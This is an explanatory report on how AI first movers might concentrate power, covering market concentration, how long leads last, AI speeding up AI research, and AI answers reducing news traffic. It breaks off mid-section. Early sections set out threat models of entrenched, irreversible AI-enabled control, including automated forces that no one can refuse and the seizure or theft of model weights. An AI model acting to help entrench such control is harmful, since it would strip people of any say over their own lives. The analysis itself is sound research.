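# How AI could concentrate power over information, weapons and medicine in its first movers

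## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

AI power concentration is the gathering of economic, political, military or informational control into fewer hands through AI. People worry about it because only a handful of organisations can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and because these models are entering news, warfare and medicine at the same time. A first mover is a company or state that develops or deploys an AI capability before its rivals. People disagree about whether being first brings lasting power, partly because they use "powerful" in different senses. They apply it to a chatbot with most of the world's users, a contractor that a defence ministry cannot do without, and a dictator whom nobody can remove.

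### Power and its extreme form

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that someone gets their way in a social relationship despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) builds on this definition, describing power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. A company with a popular product gets what it wants from willing buyers, but it has power in this sense only to the extent that it would still get its way if buyers, rivals or a government objected.

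In the extreme case, a single actor or a small group acquires power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that it sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor can gain this power by having better models than anyone else, by having more chips and data centres, or by adding AI to an existing advantage, such as a government's large security apparatus. A laboratory might pull ahead over years, or suddenly if its systems began to improve themselves. A hacker, or a state using force, might also take control of those systems overnight.

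*Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, describes disempowerment as having no meaningful say in the decisions that shape one's life. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, coercive and epistemic forms of disempowerment. The epistemic form involves control over what people know and believe. Entrenchment is the process by which a holder of power becomes hard or impossible to remove, for instance because a ruler's soldiers and officials have been automated and nobody is left who might refuse an order.

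This definition is demanding and somewhat vague. Stead and Hobbs write of "global disempowerment", so a regime that used AI to rule one country for ever might not qualify. People also cannot observe that a situation is irreversible until they have tried to reverse it and failed. Other definitions are much looser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines the risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and so making societies more unequal. One expert cited the weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index as proof that centralisation is already here. That is good evidence under the looser definition, but it is barely relevant to the first of Stead and Hobbs's components.

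AI can concentrate power without anyone planning it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class power concentration as a systemic risk, which arises from the way AI fits into economies and institutions, even when every system works as its maker intended.

### Market share, influence and irreversible control

A large market share may not last, because customers can leave. The share of web visits to AI assistants that went to OpenAI's ChatGPT fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, according to Similarweb figures in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Visits to ChatGPT rose slightly during 2026, but visits to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude grew much faster.

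An actor has influence over public decisions when a government, court or army acts differently because of what that actor wants. This does not require a large market share. In early 2026, when Claude received less than a tenth of chatbot visits, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. How much influence such a refusal has depends on how the government can respond.

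Irreversible control is a separate case, in which elections, lawsuits, competition and revolt can no longer remove whoever holds power. Stead and Hobbs describe this as a future risk, and no market share, however large, amounts to it.

One level can still lead to the next. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, draws on an argument by the economist Luigi Zingales. He reasons that a firm which dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to, because that influence can help it stay dominant. This argument describes a mechanism, and each case needs its own evidence that the mechanism is at work.

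### From chips to chatbot

Developers need compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, and ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, with no other company above 5%. Nvidia's share is higher by other measures. Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026) gives it 86% of the market for AI accelerators in 2025. Part of the difference is probably due to Google, which has used its chips mainly in its own data centres and so adds computing power without selling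 many chips.

Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out access to them. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI chip computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

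The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers then make the model. They collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model has learned the patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data and feedback on its answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

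The first movers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with Meta and SpaceXAI behind them in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from its competitor Google, and the Los Angeles Times cites a report that Anthropic plans to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years.

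A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access, or publish them. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back from people who already have a copy. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are strong in open-weight models. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models.

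The last stage is the application. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Other companies build products on models they rent from developers, so a hospital or newspaper using one of these products may depend on a developer it has no contract with. The top three chatbots in September 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in that order. Google is near the front at all four stages, an example of vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of supply.

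*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the ties between about 9,700 organisations. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most central, though the search started from 36 model developers, which favours firms of that kind. US federal agencies and the US military were among the organisations furthest towards the buying end. So the US government mostly buys its AI from others, although, unlike any other customer, it can also give its suppliers legal orders.

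### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6.

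The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms exceeds that threshold, at 2,000, but a market of six does not, at 1,667. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 5,000. American authorities would presume that the merger harms competition, and the firms would have to show otherwise.

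The index varies widely between the stages of AI supply. In the rows for computing power and chatbot visits, it is calculated from the published shares.

| What the shares count | Leader's share | HHI | Equal firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
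| AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | Nvidia, 62.5% | about 4,600 | 2.2 | Hindustan Times |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Web visits to chatbots, September 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.4% | about 3,900 | 2.6 | Infobae |

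How concentrated the AI market looks depends on what is counted. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the end user and severe near the raw materials. The conclusion about raw materials and chips looks solid, but the one about end users rests on OpenRouter, whose customers can choose among many suppliers in one place and are probably the quickest to switch. Ordinary people's chatbot use scores nearly as high as memory chips on the concentration index, and higher still if mobile apps are counted as well as websites. The Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an 81.4% share for ChatGPT on that broader basis, which gives an index of about 6,700. Akimitsu's index for the production of frontier models is around 490 by developer but above 5,500 by nationality, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

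Even a well-chosen index describes a market at only one moment. It doesn't show whether the market is contestable, meaning that a better rival can still enter and win, however few firms there are now. The chatbot market has been fairly contestable so far, since Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 9.6% in eleven months. The market for ASML's machines is not contestable, because buyers have no second supplier.

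Incumbents are often protected by switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. Developers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and AMD warns that its own tools are not directly interchangeable with it. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted in the Hindustan Times, considers a move away from Nvidia slow and costly. But NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* describes a JPMorgan report in which one AI developer needed six to twelve months to get models running on AMD chips a year ago and now needs three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is a single developer's account, but if it holds more widely, AI is weakening one of the barriers that protect its own first movers.

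### Why information, weapons and medicine

Dominating AI for information, weapons or medicine would give a company more power over people than dominating AI for accountancy, which would mainly make it rich. Information platforms affect what people believe, including about the platform's owner and the politicians who might regulate it. Weapons affect whom people have to obey. Medicine can make people and institutions dependent on a supplier. A patient on a treatment that only one company makes is in no position to leave that supplier, and neither is a hospital that has reorganised its wards around one supplier's system.

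Stead and Hobbs have headings for control over belief and for military and coercive control, but none for medicine. Medicine is closest to their case of an actor who runs AI services that critical systems depend on and uses that position to dictate terms and resist regulation. Of the three fields, medicine is therefore the least obvious source of political power.

### From an early lead to lasting power

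*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For a first mover, that explanation has four linked steps.

1. The lead lasts. Rivals, including the makers of open-weight models, do not match the capability in time.
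2. Users cannot leave, because switching costs are too high or no adequate substitute exists.
3. The holder can turn that dependence into outcomes that others resist. A high price is seldom the way. Akimitsu points out that if an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about 1%, whereas cutting off the supply stops production. China, which makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, put it under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.
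4. Correction fails. Courts, voters, regulators, rival states and the holder's own staff all prove unable to undo the result.

If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but a forecast of lasting power needs an estimate for every link. Evidence about market shares is relevant mostly to the first two.

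Even a short lead may be enough to concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leaders could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or by shaping national and international regulation while they still have the influence to do so. Someone other than the first mover could also gain this power, such as a government that seizes a laboratory's systems or a thief who copies them.

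## Do the first companies to build advanced AI keep their lead?

Leads in model quality have been short so far. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how the lead held by OpenAI's GPT-4 disappeared. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else on the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and anyone could download several of them.

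Most reasons to expect a lead to last are familiar from search engines and social networks. The one new reason is that AI can do AI research, so the owner of the best model may be able to use it to help build the next one. Most of the evidence suggests that leads erode, at least among model developers, but much of it comes from years when AI contributed little to research.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

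A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let g be the gap in quality between the leader and its closest rival. The lead feeds itself at a rate r, because a better model brings in customers, money, data or research help. Rivals catch up at a rate c, by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff or buying more chips. The next period's gap is then

(1 + r − c) × g

Suppose the leader's gap over its rivals, g, starts at 10. Each period it grows by a fraction r, because a lead helps a company extend it, and shrinks by a fraction c, because rivals copy. If r is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the gap shrinks by 10% a period and is about 3.5 after ten periods. If c is 0.1 instead, the gap grows by 10% a period and reaches about 26. Two people can therefore agree about r, differ modestly about how fast rivals copy, and make forecasts that differ by a factor of about seven. These numbers are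 illustrative, and nobody has measured r or c for a real AI company.

The rates may also change. For example, r might rise if AI took over more and more of the research. If r starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 each period while c stays at 0.3, the gap shrinks to about 7.3 over five periods, holds steady for one, and then widens to 8.9 by the tenth. Someone who saw only the first five periods could wrongly conclude that the lead would disappear.

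The formula has one obvious flaw. A positive gap always stays positive, so the rival never overtakes the leader, whereas real AI companies overtake each other quite often.

### Training costs and running costs

Korinek and Vipra separate three kinds of cost. Pre-training costs a lot, but the developer pays for it only once per model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less, and each answer costs little to produce. A developer's average cost therefore falls as it sells more. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work, a developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, and one that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. The same model can check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a company that leads in general models can enter news, weapons or medicine without starting from nothing.

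The cost of entering the field has risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and another that spending on computing for frontier models was tripling every year. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, partly because OpenAI could not spare the chips and partly because researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

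High fixed costs imply that few companies will survive, but the first company may not be one of them, and it may struggle to make a profit even if it is. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Under the leaderboard's formula, that lead gave OpenAI's model a 1 / (1 + 10^(−37/400)), or 55%, chance of winning any given vote against Google's. When products are this similar, sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the running cost, so even the leader struggles to recover the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and they took this as a sign that any company willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders.

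Building advanced AI now takes a great deal of money. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), which cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. That forecast already looks low, since the plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. A newcomer can rent the resulting data centres, as Anthropic does, but only on terms their owners accept.

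Running costs may also matter more than they did in 2024. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computing per task than chatbots, so the OECD thinks the effective cost of using AI could rise even as the price per word falls. If running costs made up most of the total, being the biggest seller would give a company less of an advantage in average cost, and having secured the most chips would matter more.

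### Data and habit

In a data feedback loop, use of a system produces data that improves it, and the improvement attracts more use. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary of his work with Vipra, lists this loop among the forces that could tip the market towards a monopoly or a few firms. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, the economist Hagiu (2024) distinguishes it from an ordinary network effect, in which each new customer directly makes the product more valuable to the others, as on a telephone network. He also distinguishes learning across users, which improves the product for everybody, from learning within a user, which improves it only for the person who supplied the data.

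If a model learns across users, a newcomer with few customers offers everyone a worse product. Learning within each user instead creates a switching cost. The newcomer can compete equally for people who have never used an assistant, but it will struggle to win over a doctor whose current assistant has spent two years learning how she writes her notes.

It is unclear how much learning across users improves frontier models. Developers can have models generate training data, and Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 forecast that about 70% of the data for GPT-5 would be synthetic. This replaces data with computing power, which helps companies that have the chips. In specialised fields, the customer often owns the useful data. A hospital can use its own treatment records to fine-tune one supplier's model or another's. But newcomers face a more closed internet than OpenAI did when it started. By 2024,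 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting programs, though companies that had already copied their pages presumably still had the copies.

Early customers did not give OpenAI a lasting commercial lead. At the end of 2023, its models powered products with 69% of the world's spending on generative AI, including Microsoft's 30%, while Anthropic's share was too small to be listed separately. By May 2026, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* This is only limited evidence that switching costs are low. The whole market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, so most of Anthropic's revenue must come from new spending rather than from customers who left OpenAI. Latecomers can grow in a fast-growing market without taking customers from the leader, so lock-in will be tested when growth slows.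 The OECD expects switching costs to rise as companies build AI agents into their computer systems and buy security products to go with them.

### Control over supplies and access

A company that owns chips, data centres and a model can charge itself less than it charges rivals, bundle its assistant with software people already use, or refuse to supply a competitor. The OECD warns that such tactics can make a market harder for competitors to enter even while prices fall. Ownership ties extend these companies' reach. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI required investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Earlier that year, Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff, absorbing a competitor without formally buying it.

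Google rents computing power to Anthropic, one of its two closest rivals. If Google refused, it would lose a very large customer, probably to Amazon. This incentive lasts only while several cloud companies have chips to spare.

In 2023, according to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The more recent shares are 61% and 86%, but the definitions differ, so part of the decline may not be real. These leads have still lasted for years, much longer than leads in AI models, which have lasted for months.

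A leader can also practise selective access, giving its most capable model only to chosen users. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos models for security reasons, and the OECD cites this as a case that could give the chosen companies an unfair advantage and tie them to their supplier. A developer that withholds its best model also keeps rivals from using it in their research, while still using it in its own.

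### How quickly leaders have changed

The best evidence that early leads erode comes from the OECD. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Three years ago, two developers had a model on it. Now eight do, including newcomers as well as technology giants. A place on the frontier typically lasts only a few months.

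Prices have followed a similar pattern. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months, or roughly half every year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports a much steeper fall of about 13-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The two figures probably differ because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, while the OECD's index covers the whole market. Epoch AI's figure is encouraging for followers because it means last year's best performance soon becomes cheap, though this year's best may still be expensive.

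A developer can hold the lead for much longer than any one of its models does. Epoch AI lists the models that set records on its index of overall capability. Google held the record at the end of March 2025, lost it to OpenAI in April, regained it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and lost it to OpenAI again 23 days later. OpenAI then kept it until at least early March 2026. Although the record changed hands three times, OpenAI held it for about 300 of those 340 days, mostly by replacing its own models. The margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI model that displaced it overlap, so the leading company's advantage is sometimes too small for the index to measure reliably.

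Open-weight models limit how far a leader can exploit its position, because customers can always use them instead. The best open-weight models trail the best released closed models by some months. Their full distance from the frontier is greater, because the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

The OECD still expects the risks to competition to intensify. It warns that rapid improvements in capability, together with preferential deals over chips and cloud services, may give a handful of companies "definitive advantages". In support, it cites work by Hagiu and Julian Wright, among others, on data feedback loops, customer lock-in and AI that improves itself. Despite turnover among companies, leading models are still made mostly in the United States and China.

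### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek calls the newest mechanism an "intelligence feedback loop". A laboratory with the best AI model uses it to develop the next generation sooner, then uses that generation to speed up the one after, and may pull far ahead. In the small model above, this is a reason for r to rise over time.

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it published an eleven-week study of Anthropic, based on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI itself may account for 80% of the acceleration, according to *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report from stol.it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It stressed that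 the 80% figure is uncertain and that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important phases of training entirely on its own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the loop down, so outsiders cannot check the part of the study that matters most for a forecast.

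Other evidence suggests the same but is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, though this clearly doesn't mean they make eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in one of METR's *Notes* that this increase plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The loop of AI improving AI widens a company's lead only if it runs faster there than at rivals and the company keeps the results secret. Neither condition is guaranteed. METR (2026) examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. Muon, a training method from the contest, has been used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. AI agents have already contributed four improvements that anyone can copy.

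### What OpenAI's loss figures do and do not show

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well its models perform after pre-training alone. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI tests these predictions on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The score, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. The recent model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

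In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI, the company that was first to market, is weak evidence of a runaway lead because it is measured against slow years. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI was improving its models during those years, but mainly by training them to reason after pre-training, which this score does not capture. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that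 OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the company was catching up to where it should have been, and its improvement will slow. OpenAI's own explanation is fairly similar. It credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

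Two indices of overall capability show no break in trend where OpenAI's loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note that tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A laboratory can therefore improve sharply on one ingredient of capability without improving as sharply overall.

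The figures also come from a single company, so they can't be used to measure its lead over another. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, which benefits from the new pre-training, scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Anthropic has not published its loss. Even if it did, the numbers might not be comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft's head of AI raises this problem in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

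Microsoft has supplied the only direct comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting from there to 0.76 means cutting the loss by 0.059, which would take four and a half months at OpenAI's recent pace and would have taken more than two and a half years at its old pace. Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI and may not be a typical rival, but the same arithmetic applies to any follower. A rival that stays exactly six months behind had a loss 0.011 higher than OpenAI's when progress was slow and has one 0.078 higher now, so the same lag in time has become a gap in ability seven times as wide.

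OpenAI's data do not show a widening lead over Anthropic or Google. Anthropic has accelerated too, so two or three companies will more likely stay close together while everyone else falls further behind in ability, even if their lag in months does not grow.

### Two forecasts and how to tell them apart

People who expect leads to keep eroding can point to past erosion and to reasons to expect more. Ideas leak through papers, departing staff and theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 role-playing games in which teams acted as governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. This evidence is only suggestive, because games reflect their designers' assumptions. Leaders also slow themselves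 down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks on safety grounds and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. AI may also help researchers less than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts imply.

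People who expect a lead to widen can accept nearly all of this. They argue that leads eroded while humans did the research, slowly enough for rivals to copy one idea before the next arrived. Once AI does most of the work, an idea that takes six months to leak to a rival may be much less useful, because the leader will have advanced further in that time. The leader can also keep its strongest model for internal use, and rivals cannot copy the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips it runs on. Past turnover doesn't refute this argument, just as the first five periods of the small model did not show what would happen in the last five.

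The top few AI developers are now so close that any lead among them will probably erode over the next year or so. Erosion is less likely for the lead those few hold over everyone else, or for any lead if AI comes to run most research by itself.

- **Loss on a shared test.** Microsoft's head of AI has suggested scoring models per byte of text rather than per token, so that companies with different tokens could compare results. A series for four or five developers, including their unreleased models, would show whether the gap is growing in ability as well as in months.
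- **Speed-up from AI at the leader and at its rivals.** METR's figure of 1.9 means little for a lead until someone produces the same figure for Google, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory. It would have to be an estimate, since METR (2026) considers an accurate experiment on researchers with and without AI very difficult to run.
- **Time to copy.** If rivals match a new capability in six months, then four, then three, ideas are still spreading faster than leaders can use them. If the interval lengthens as research accelerates, they are not.
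- **The price a leader can charge.** A company with a real and lasting lead should be able to hold its price well above running cost without losing customers to the next-best model. In 2024 nobody could.
- **Switching by established customers.** Market shares mix new customers with old ones. The share of large users who move when a better model appears, and what the move costs them, would measure lock-in directly.

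## Do AI answers concentrate the audience for news?

AI answers may be concentrating the audience for news, but the evidence does not establish it. Any company whose AI answers questions about the news stands between publishers and their readers, even if the best AI model changes every few months. AI answers take visitors away from websites; in the best experiment so far, people clicked through about 40% less often when an AI summary appeared. AI systems also cite a narrower set of news outlets than people visit, but nobody has yet shown that audiences follow those citations.

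### From a list of links to one answer

An ordinary search engine ranks pages and shows about nine links. The reader clicks one, and the page's publisher gains a visitor. An AI system instead selects some of the pages it finds, summarises them and attaches a few links, which the reader can still click but after already getting an answer.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that usually appear above the ordinary results, show three sources unless the reader asks for more, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots link to about as few sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions and counted between 1.3 and 4.0 links per response, even though the prompts told the models to cite sources. Models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate.

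Search engines already had great influence over which publishers people found, but now a reader can get what they wanted from an AI answer without visiting any publisher. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) calls this the "paradox of reuse", in which websites supply the content that makes a search platform useful and the platform then stops sending them readers.

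Few people deliberately go to a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call chatbots their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Growth was uneven, and according to Press Gazette, use for news is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

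AI summaries in search reach far more people than chatbots do, because they appear without users having to choose them. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' searches. For now, Google's decisions about search probably affect publishers more than anything a chatbot company does.

### What publishers lose

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the loss with a field experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google. For another 374, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

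When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 websites per search, while people who were not shown it clicked on 0.61. The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 72%. In a later summary of the work, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike when Google produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

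Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches, so the loss of clicks across all searches was smaller than on searches with an overview. Overall, clicks fell by about 19%, from 0.64 per search to 0.52. Links inside the overviews offset little of this loss, as they attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

The experiment detected no benefit to readers, since people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google and found information just as easily. Clicks on advertisements did not measurably change either, so there is no sign that Google lost advertising income when publishers lost visitors.

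The remaining 295 participants used AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked on only 0.36 websites per search, but this evidence is weaker because many dropped out or found ways around AI Mode.

The experiment covered all kinds of websites on desktop computers, but news is partly protected because Google disables overviews for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on only 8.1% of trending searches, but on 93.8% of searches about what a particular American politician is known for. Publishers therefore probably lose more readers for background articles and explainers than for the day's news.

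Other evidence also suggests a loss of visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers, whose visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so AI may not explain the whole fall. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that AI overviews would reduce Wikipedia's visits from search by about 1.2 billion a year if their measured effect persisted.

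Publishers can block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, but news publishers that did so lost total traffic, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), perhaps because fewer people came across their names. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's search results and overviews both cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN and the BBC, that its Gemini model never cited. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages in Gemini.

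### Why lost revenue may lead to mergers

Visits bring publishers advertising income, subscribers and information about their readers. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) argues that losing this income will favour larger news companies, because a newsroom costs about the same to run however many people read it.

Suppose two newsrooms each cost $9.5 million a year to run and earn $10 million, half of it from visitors who arrive through search. If AI answers cut that search revenue by a fifth, each newsroom earns $9 million and loses $500,000. If the two merge and save $1 million by sharing reporters, the combined newsroom breaks even, but readers have one newsroom instead of two. Nobody has measured whether AI answers cause mergers, and a struggling publisher might also cut staff, raise its subscription price or close.

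Fewer owners may also mean less freedom for journalists. Carragher and Carley compared their measures of concentration with a survey of journalists in 55 countries. Journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for national income, internet access and population. The correlation is moderate and does not prove that concentration causes the pressure.

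### Which outlets AI systems cite

Carragher and Carley used Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, to identify the owners of 9,761 digital news outlets. They combined the ownership data with estimates of each outlet's traffic to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of news audience concentration in 77 countries. They then compared traffic with citations from seven AI systems: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok, Perplexity and GPT-4o.

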